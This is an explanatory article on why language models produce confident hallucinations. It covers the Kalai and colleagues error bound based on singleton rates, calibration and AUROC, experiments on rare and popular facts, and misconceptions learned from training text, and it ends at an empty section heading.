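# Confident wrong answers from language models with incomplete training data, and whether models can signal what they do not know

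## How language models are trained and what counts as a confident wrong answer

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them and answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of the answers are false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Many hallucinations concern topics that the model's training data covered thinly, wrongly or not at all, and the wording often gives no hint of this. A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt.

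In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each reply had the format the prompt asked for, and a reader would have had no cue to check it unless they saw that the three dates disagreed.

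### Pretraining and post-training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce three different dates.

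The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text and, at each position, adjust its internal parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the training text has no "true/false" labels, only examples of fluent language.

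Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first fine-tune the base model on examples so that it follows instructions, then optimise it on human feedback and, more recently, reward it for verifiably correct answers to reasoning problems. Post-training could also teach a model to say when it does not have an answer, but much of the scoring that guides development gives no credit for that.

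A model learns English grammar and people's birthdays from the same text. Almost every sentence is evidence about grammar, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and can't be worked out from patterns in the rest of the text. In OpenAI's analogy, an algorithm given millions of labelled pet photographs can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph, because birthdays are essentially random. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the error rate of base models from this contrast.

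Experiments on small models are consistent with this. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared versions of an early language model, RoBERTa, pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. About 10 to 100 million words were enough for most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested, but commonsense knowledge took far more. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, traced the training of Pythia-70M, a very small model, using snapshots its developers had published from throughout its 143,000 training steps. The model completed idioms and matched grammatical forms by step 3,000. "Tokyo" first became its top answer for the capital of Japan at step 8,000, and "Washington", the answer to another factual prompt, did so only at step 32,000. "Tokyo" then lost first place for most of the period between steps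 12,000 and 56,000, and was the top answer in only 10 of the 38 snapshots. A few hand-picked prompts on one very small model cannot establish when larger models learn these things, but fluency came well before facts, as Zhang and colleagues' result would suggest.

How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model retains it. In the *LMEnt* (2025) experiments, models forgot some facts after more than a thousand appearances and learned others that appeared ten times or fewer. The stage of training at which a fact appears may also matter.

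### Three kinds of data insufficiency

Data insufficiency means that the model lacks the information needed for a correct answer. It may never have learned the fact, as with Kalai's birthday, or the question may concern an event after the end of its training data. The question may also be about a person or place invented for a test, about which there was nothing to learn. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,000 questions built partly from such material.

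A model may also have learned something false. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example that popular accounts often credit Thomas Edison alone with creating the light bulb, although he developed and commercialised it and was not its original inventor. A model that has read the popular account many times is prone to repeat it.

The prompt may also leave out something the answer depends on. Kirichenko and colleagues imagine a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The dose would be 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram one. No amount of veterinary text in the training data would reveal this dog's weight, so a good answer is to ask for it.

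These gaps may affect a model's answers in different ways, so there is no reason to assume that one warning signal will catch them all. If a model never learned a date, its probabilities may spread over many dates, and repeated attempts will then disagree, as they did for Kalai. A model that saw the Edison story many times in training may give the same wrong answer every time with high probability, so asking again does not expose the error. The question about the dog visibly omits its weight, but a model can still make one up and do the multiplication correctly.

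Models can also get a fact wrong even though they have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as recalled if the model answered each of four plain questions correctly more often than not, with two questions in each direction (for example, which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, failed the recall test on 25 to 33% of them. The recall standard is strict, and the storage figures do not carry over to an obituary in a local newspaper, because developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data. Still, the results show that a wrong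 answer is poor evidence, by itself, that the fact was missing from training.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a model can access the relevant knowledge by asking the question again in about ten phrasings that add no hints. If any phrasing brings out the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible. If none does, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. This check can miss knowledge that an eleventh phrasing would have brought out, and it can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge.

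### Confident wording and abstention

"Confident" can describe the wording of an answer, the percentage that a model reports when asked, or the probability that it assigned to the answer while generating it. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Şenol and colleagues do much the same, sorting responses into abstentions, hedged answers, confident correct answers and confident wrong answers. They separately ask for a percentage but do not use it in the sorting. An answer can therefore be a confident error even if the model gave it a low probability. The birthday replies seem to be an example, since all three were stated without hedging although the process that generated them evidently had no settled date.

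Some wrong answers are hard to classify as confident or hedged. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong expansions. ChatGPT's reply began with a note that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The careful-sounding opening expresses no doubt about the invented phrase.

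Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is lacking. Kirichenko and colleagues also count responses that communicate caveats or answer only part of the question. Şenol and colleagues classify hedged answers separately from abstentions. They would count "Possibly 3 July, but I am not certain" as a hedge, while Kirichenko and colleagues might count it as an abstention, so abstention rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

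Published hallucination rates may also include answers that expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so.

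### Lack of knowledge and real randomness

A model can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because it lacks knowledge. Uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no further data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and more information can reduce it. Uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is epistemic, since the date is fixed and one reliable document would settle it.

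It is hard to tell from a model's output whether the model lacks the answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model without the answer tends to spread its probability more evenly over the candidates. But a model that has the answer may also spread its probability, because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally correct. For example, a model that knows the capital of Japan may divide its probability between "Tokyo" and "It is Tokyo".

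*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division of uncertainty too crude for language models, and the dog's prescription gives one reason to agree. The uncertainty there looks epistemic because the owner could remove it with a single number, but it also resembles the coin's because more training data would never remove it. The Edison error fits the division even less well. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the false account, it is wrong with no uncertainty of either kind to detect.

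### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives ten answers with 70% confidence in each, it is calibrated at that level if seven are right and overconfident if only four are. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

Calibration describes a group of answers and does not identify the wrong ones. Suppose the ten questions above asked for seven national capitals and three private birthdays, and the model got every capital right and every birthday wrong. It is perfectly calibrated because it assigned 70% confidence to each answer and got seven out of ten right, but the false birthdays are confident errors if it stated them flatly. Even at 99% confidence, a calibrated model gets about ten of every 1,000 answers wrong, and a reader has little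 reason to check them. Low confidence doesn't warn the reader either if the text doesn't express it. A model that guesses birthdays at random, with a probability of 1/365 for each date, is perfectly calibrated because it is right about once in 365 attempts, but nearly every date it prints is false.

To judge whether a signal separates wrong answers from right ones, researchers commonly use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each answer gets a warning score, with higher scores for more suspect answers. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take four answers:

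| Answer | Warning score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No |
| B | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | No |
| D | 0.1 | Yes |

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs: A with B, A with D, C with B, and C with D. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except C with B, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.75, even if that changed calibration. In the example of the capitals and birthdays, all ten answers have the same confidence, so every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated in that example, but its confidence is useless for finding the three errors.

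An AUROC figure also depends on the mixture of errors in the test. A score based on disagreement between repeated answers could do very well on birthdays the model had not learned and no better than chance on errors like the one about Edison. If the test were mostly birthdays, the combined figure would still be high.

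## Why facts missing from the training data come out as fluent errors

A base model can produce false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. A program could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting documents from an error-free collection, but it would predict new text poorly, and pretraining optimizes for prediction. Kalai and colleagues showed in September 2025 that a model that fits its training text well will also generate errors. For facts like birthdays, they put the error rate at roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data.

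### Using a text generator as a classifier

The argument links generation, in which a model produces a statement, to classification, in which a program labels a statement valid or invalid. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala said roughly that "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate."

Take all plausible statements of some kind and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training distribution, p, puts all its probability on V. The base model, p̂, may put some on E, and the total it puts there is its error rate, err. The model becomes a classifier if we label a statement valid whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Now test this classifier on a mixture. Half the test items are true statements, each as common as it is in the training distribution, and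 half are false statements picked at random. The share that the classifier mislabels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Corollary 1 of the paper states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the absolute difference between p̂(A), the total probability the model gives to A, and p(A), the total probability the training distribution gives to A.

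For example, suppose the statements are the birthdays of 100 people who are written about equally often, and the training data cover only 80 of them. The model gives probability 1/100 to the right date for each covered person. For each of the other 20, it divides 1/100 evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 × 364 = 36,400 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. Each date for an uncovered person has probability 1/36,500, just under the threshold, so the classifier labels them all false. It is therefore right about every false statement and wrong about 20 of the 100 true ones. True statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The second term is 100/36,400, or about 0.003. Miscalibration is zero because the model and the training distribution both give the covered people 80% of the probability. The bound is 0.197, just below the model's actual error rate of 0.20 × 364/365, or 0.199.

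The general proof covers the two errors a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. The true statements that the classifier rejects lie below the threshold. Doubling their share of the test gives the total probability that the training distribution puts on everything below the threshold, and the model's total there is the same to within δ. At most |V| true statements lie below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so little of the model's total can go to them and the rest goes to false statements.

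The bound is useful only if δ is small, and the training objective tends to make it small. If every probability above the threshold is multiplied by a common factor s and all probabilities are then rescaled to total 1, the slope of the average training penalty with respect to s at s = 1 is exactly p̂(A) − p(A), and δ is the size of this slope. If the slope is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by putting all its probability on the 80 covered people, which would raise δ to 0.2 and make the bound useless. But the model would then give probability zero to the next true sentence about one of the other 20, and the penalty for that is infinite.

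A small δ is a weak calibration condition, since a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it perfectly. Some evidence suggests that real base models also meet stronger ones. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities are close to its actual accuracy after pretraining but match it much less well after reinforcement learning. However, those charts come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), notes that this differs from calibration over generated statements.

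Missing data is only one reason a classifier can fail, and the same inequality applies to the others. A trigram model, the standard design of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it is trained on. They put letter-counting errors in the same category. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got 1. More facts in the training data would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 either.

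### Counting what the training data left out

For birthdays, the classification error depends on how many people are missing from the training data. Nobody can count them directly, but they can be estimated with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 12/100. This works because if we pick one of the 100 records at random, there is exactly a 12% chance that its species appears nowhere among the other 99. The next bird is compared with 100 records instead of 99, which is nearly the same situation, so its chance of belonging to a new species is about 12% too.

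Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts using the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. It estimates the probability that the next example will answer a question that was never answered in the training data.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples rather than people, so famous people weigh heavily in it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 birthday sentences are about ten celebrities and the other 200 are about 200 different private people. The singleton rate is 0.20, although 200 of the 210 people appear only once. The theorem's error rate is weighted the same way because it assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear once and a base model gets at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Both percentages should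 be read as weighted by how often each person's birthday appears.

What remains is to connect unseen questions to classification errors. Training cannot depend on an answer that the training data do not contain, so for the purposes of the proof one can pretend that nature picks the unseen birthdays after training has finished. Say the classifier accepts a fraction q of the 365 dates for some unseen person. It then rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random false date with probability q. True and false statements each make up half the test, so its expected error is one half, whatever q is. Doubling this gives back the whole probability of the unseen facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With allowances for chance, the result is Theorem 2, which holds with at least 99% probability:

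err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is there because every question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and no miscalibration, the floor depends strongly on the size of the training set:

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Floor on the error rate |
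|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none |

The proof guarantees less about small datasets, but that does not make them safer. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate for birthdays is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N. With 100 million examples, this upper bound is 0.201, so the theory bounds this algorithm's error rate between 0.180 and 0.201.

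The algorithm also helps explain the confident wording. It memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it replies "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. But people seldom write that they do not know someone's birthday. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a completion such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions. A base model that imitates its sources therefore gives a date in the usual format. Post-trained models also give plausible wrong answers. Asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university is right and the title is plausible for the field, but the real title is different and the year was 2001.

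### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary. They call facts such as 572 < 120,523 systematic, because a model can work them out from rules and has no statistical reason to get them wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the same division. Many real facts lie in between. For example, a person's name carries some information about their nationality. If a pattern narrowed an unseen fact to two equally likely answers, a guess would be wrong half the time instead of 364 times in 365, so the floor would have to be lower.

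The theory has more trouble explaining invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. In one American case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting court decisions that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala argue that references should have a low singleton rate, because authors, institutions and indexes all advertise publications, and even an uncited paper tends to appear in several places. On their account, the statistics of missing facts therefore do not force a model to invent references.

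They suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's parameters have to store much else besides article titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) supports this possibility with a small experiment. A network with one parameter per fact learned to separate a set of facts from non-facts, but it gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. When the training put more weight on recognising the facts, the share of non-facts with high confidence rose sharply. These errors would be more troublesome for a reader than random birthdays, because the model's own probabilities would not distinguish them from facts. If capacity is the problem, letting the model consult a database of facts while it answers should help. Kalai and Vempala point out that this holds even for a database built entirely from the training data.

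The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real text contains many, which base models may repeat, so this assumption makes the floor conservative. The theorem further assumes that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact can take several forms, in which case the floor would still hold, but varied wording makes the singleton rate hard to measure. A program that counts exact sentences would treat one birthday phrased three ways as three singletons. Neither paper measures the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus. Kalai and Vempala argue indirectly that it may be substantial, because developers remove duplicate documents and because in many skewed distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. They give the unremarkable details in public meeting notes as an example.

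Finally, the error floor applies only if users ask about things as often as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and say that error rates may be higher when the condition is not met. Error rates could also be lower. If people ask about Einstein's birthday far more often than the birthdays of strangers in local obituaries, most of their questions will concern facts that the model has seen many times. An error floor computed from a corpus therefore does not predict how often a particular user will get a wrong answer.

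### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala titled their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli went further in 2024 with *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim of inevitability with a counterexample. A system would never hallucinate if it used a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, used a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Corollary 1 implies that an error-free model of unlearnable facts cannot be calibrated in the sense of δ. The errors are therefore unavoidable only for a base model that fits its training text, and post-training can move a model away from that fit. Vempala said in his talk that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

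The counterexample settles the question as literally posed, but it is much weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants because the system in it answers so few questions. Researchers have also studied what a model has to give up to avoid errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A "language" here is an abstract set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements.

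In one version of the 2024 bound, an error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer implies any hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) proves that, even with a large corpus, a model that puts any probability on statements outside its training data must hallucinate at a rate comparable to that probability if true statements are sparse among the unseen ones. This holds whether the model spreads the probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few. Within this framework, only a model that never goes beyond what it has observed avoids hallucination completely.

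Covering fewer valid strings does not always let an algorithm hallucinate less. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for any positive hallucination rate and any coverage up to half of the valid strings. In each collection, some algorithm achieves the chosen rate and coverage, but no algorithm can hallucinate less, even by covering less, or cover more, even by hallucinating more. These collections are worst cases, and it is unclear how closely human knowledge resembles them.

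These results are consistent with the reply from Kalai and colleagues, because a refusal to answer is not a false statement. But they do show why it is hard to avoid errors and stay useful. An assistant is useful partly because it says true things that no training document contains, like the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before. It has to abstain on the stranger's birthday and still answer the sum. The theorem allows such a model but gives no method for building one.

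### Experiments with rare facts

Researchers had connected rarity with error before any of these theorems. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues published *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, where "long tail" refers to the many things that each appear only a few times. They found that models answered questions less accurately when the people, places or things involved were rare in the pretraining data, and their evidence indicated that the rarity was a cause. The models they tested are now several generations old, but a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, lists rare knowledge as a persistent weakness. Part of the reason, according to the survey, is that a fact's average influence on the model's parameters during training is proportional to how often it appears, so later updates from more common material can overwrite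 what the model learned from a rare fact.

Miao and Kearns (2025) test the singleton bound more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took 20,000 true film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They gave each record a number of copies drawn from a chosen probability distribution, sampled 5,000 training examples from those copies, and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 records, and Miao and Kearns counted any record not among the 20,000 true ones as a hallucination. They could vary the singleton rate by changing the distribution of copies, without changing anything else about the model.

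With a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts have very many copies, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45% as the singleton rate went from 0 to 80%. A Zipf distribution, which is similarly lopsided, gave similar results. With a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the singleton rate stayed between 70 and 90% at every setting tested, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker.

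The Pareto result agrees with the theory in direction, but 45% is well below 80%. The bound permits such a gap only because it subtracts miscalibration and an allowance for chance, so these models must have been considerably miscalibrated to begin with. The errors also come partly from a different source than the guesses in the theorem. A bigram model chooses the year based only on the genre. If the training data include the correct record for *Dune: Part Two* and one for a science fiction film from 2016, the model can still produce a record that assigns *Dune: Part Two* to 2016. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding context hallucinated less. The errors in their experiment therefore reflect both missing facts and the kind of weakness that the trigram example illustrates.

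They also tested the miscalibration term by varying it. After training, they counted some of the training examples a second time, which made the model overconfident in those examples without changing the singleton rate. Doubling as few as 312 of the 5,000 examples sharply raised miscalibration. Hallucination fell as miscalibration rose, by up to half when the singleton rate was high. Doubling all 5,000 returned both measures to their starting values, because it left the proportions unchanged. Miao and Kearns therefore suggest that developers may be removing too many duplicates from training data. That is a large extrapolation from bigram models of film records, and they did not test it on a model of practical size.

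To test a modern language model, they invented a million statements about people debating a secret message found in a cave, full of random numbers, made-up names and strings of random characters. They put more than 1,000 of these at a time into a prompt for Google's Gemini and had it produce its own. Over 100 rounds at each setting, hallucination increased with the singleton rate under the Pareto distribution but showed no relation to that rate under the Gaussian. But Gemini read the statements in its prompt instead of learning them in training. And since each true statement contains a random string that nobody could guess, practically the only way to produce a true one was to copy it. The experiment may show mainly that a model copies repeated material more readily than material it has seen once.

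### Which wrong answer takes the place of a missing fact

The theorem's idealised algorithm picks an unseen answer at random. If real models did the same, asking again would expose their errors, as it did for Kalai's birthday. But evidence suggests that their wrong answers are often less random.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is much smaller but appears about 212 million times in the training data of the open model OLMo-2, against 67 million for Brazil. The researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with varying amounts of correct comparisons, and identified the simple rule that best predicted the models' choices at each stage. Early on, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more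 often, which works fairly well because larger countries do get mentioned more. Later, they tended to choose the country in a particular position in the question. Only models whose training data contained enough comparisons learned to choose by size. Models trained with no comparisons, or with one part in 10,000, kept choosing by position.

Even in models that learned the task, accuracy stayed higher when the correct answer was also the more frequent name. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text, although not every phase appeared for every task and size. A model that falls back on frequency or position favors a particular answer, so it may well repeat the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same question.

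*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes how common facts can crowd out rare ones. If a corpus states that brand A's shoes are red a thousand times more often than it states that brand B's are blue, a model can do well by associating "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand. It will then answer "red" with high probability when asked about brand B. To test whether the rare answer had disappeared, Liu and colleagues had base models list several of their most probable answers to each question. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 13% of the time, but its list included the right answer 32% of the time. On a set of facts from Wikidata, the figures were 21% and 67%. Some of these hits must be luck, because a list of likely professions will often include the person's actual one. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the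 model had learned many of these facts but ranked a more common answer above them.

Their remedy fits this explanation. They identified the popular wrong answers to each question, then trained the model to make those less likely and the right answer more likely. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA to 38%, compared with 30% after further training on the facts alone.

### Searching the training text for gaps

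If rarity in the training data leads to errors, one precaution is to check how well the data cover a question before trusting the answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They used the RedPajama-INCITE models, whose training text is public, and indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of that text so that they could quickly count any sequence of tokens. They then had models of 3 and 7 billion parameters answer questions from three standard sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions with no supporting text, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer.

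For each question, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens occurred in the corpus. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out of the questions, and the sequences in the model's answers. One question asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "Published on Feb 21, 1848". The fragment "on Feb 21" occurs in the corpus thousands of times, but its frequency has almost no bearing on whether the model has learned who wrote the book.

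The counts alone predicted correctness poorly. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, counts from the question reached an AUROC of about 0.6, so a correctly answered question had more familiar wording than a wrongly answered one only about 60% of the time. On CoQA, question counts had no measurable relation to correctness, as one would expect when the passage supplies the answer. On the factual questions, very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was defaulting to stock phrases. In every set, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer was a better single predictor, and it requires no search of the corpus.

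Zhang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each, so chance was 50%. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree scored 77.3% with the answer's log-probability alone and 78.1% with the counts and the question's log-probability added. On CoQA, the same additions raised accuracy from 71.2 to 72.8%. The largest gain was on NQ-Open, from 58.8 to 72.7%, but results there varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on log-probability scored 64.2%. At least some of the signal from the counts was unrelated to what the model knew. One branch of a decision tree for NQ-Open isolated 57 wrong outputs, and in every example the paper prints from that branch, the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer.

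Counting how often exact wording appears in the training data is a poor way to tell whether the data contains a fact. In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of the five-token sequences and 21% of the four-token ones occurred nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many of these were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". Models evidently handle unfamiliar wording all the time, so a count of zero does not mean that a fact is missing. A high count does not mean that the fact is present either, since all the words of a question can be common while the fact that connects them never appears. Counting facts instead of words should work better, but it requires a program that recognises the same fact in different phrasings, and such programs also make mistakes.

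Even with better counting, outsiders would have trouble checking a model's coverage. Few developers release both a model and its complete training text, as RedPajama's did. Where the text is available, a model may still fail to recall facts that appear in it. Models in the *LMEnt* experiments forgot some facts after more than a thousand appearances. With a good count of facts, the singleton rate could indicate that a base model will get at least a fifth of some class of birthdays wrong, but not which ones. For judging individual answers, the model's own probabilities did better than the corpus in all three question sets that Zhang and colleagues tried, although popular wrong answers of the kind that Liu and colleagues describe can also have high probabilities.

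## How errors and contradictions in the training data are learned as facts

Training data omit some facts and also contain many false statements. A model learns the false statements the same way as true ones, because pretraining scores it only on how well it predicts the next token.

### Repetition and truth

Suppose 100 passages in the training data say who invented the light bulb. Eighty credit Edison alone, and 20 give the fuller history. If a model gives the popular account probability q and the fuller one 1 − q, its average penalty is:

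−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8. A model that put 99% probability on the fuller account would have an average penalty of 3.69, so training pushes it back towards the proportions in the text. The model can do better only if something else in a passage predicts which account will follow. If historians' articles tend to give the fuller account and quiz sites the popular one, it can learn to give each in its usual setting. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly argued that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would probably be untruthful in the same contexts as the people whose writing it imitated.

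Truth could still have an advantage if false statements were harder to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. Krestnikov compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the total it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

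With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. With the consistent false rule it gave about 49%, so the correct solution had no advantage. Models of up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The correct solution did have a slight advantage over another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour whichever account is simpler to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew the evidence for this claim after finding that the scoring method had produced it.

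Frequency had a much larger effect. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of test pairs. When 80% did, it ranked the false solution higher in 90% of pairs. These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, but nothing in the results suggests that pretraining alone would correct a common error.

### Common misconceptions

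*TruthfulQA* (2021), the best-known test of popular errors, has questions in 38 categories. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because the training text makes it likely. GPT-3 gave many such answers. More parameters and data should reduce the errors a model makes because it learned its training text poorly, but a model that repeats a common misconception has learned the text correctly. *TruthfulQA* therefore warned that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

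GPT-3 is obsolete, so its answers are weak evidence about models in 2026. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for five years and developers may have trained on them or on corrections of the same beliefs. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about which published sources disagree. The three strongest models failed to give any documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3% of the questions. However, the test counts popular and less popular accounts alike as correct, so it cannot show whether these models have stopped repeating misconceptions.

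### From a scanned page to a model's output

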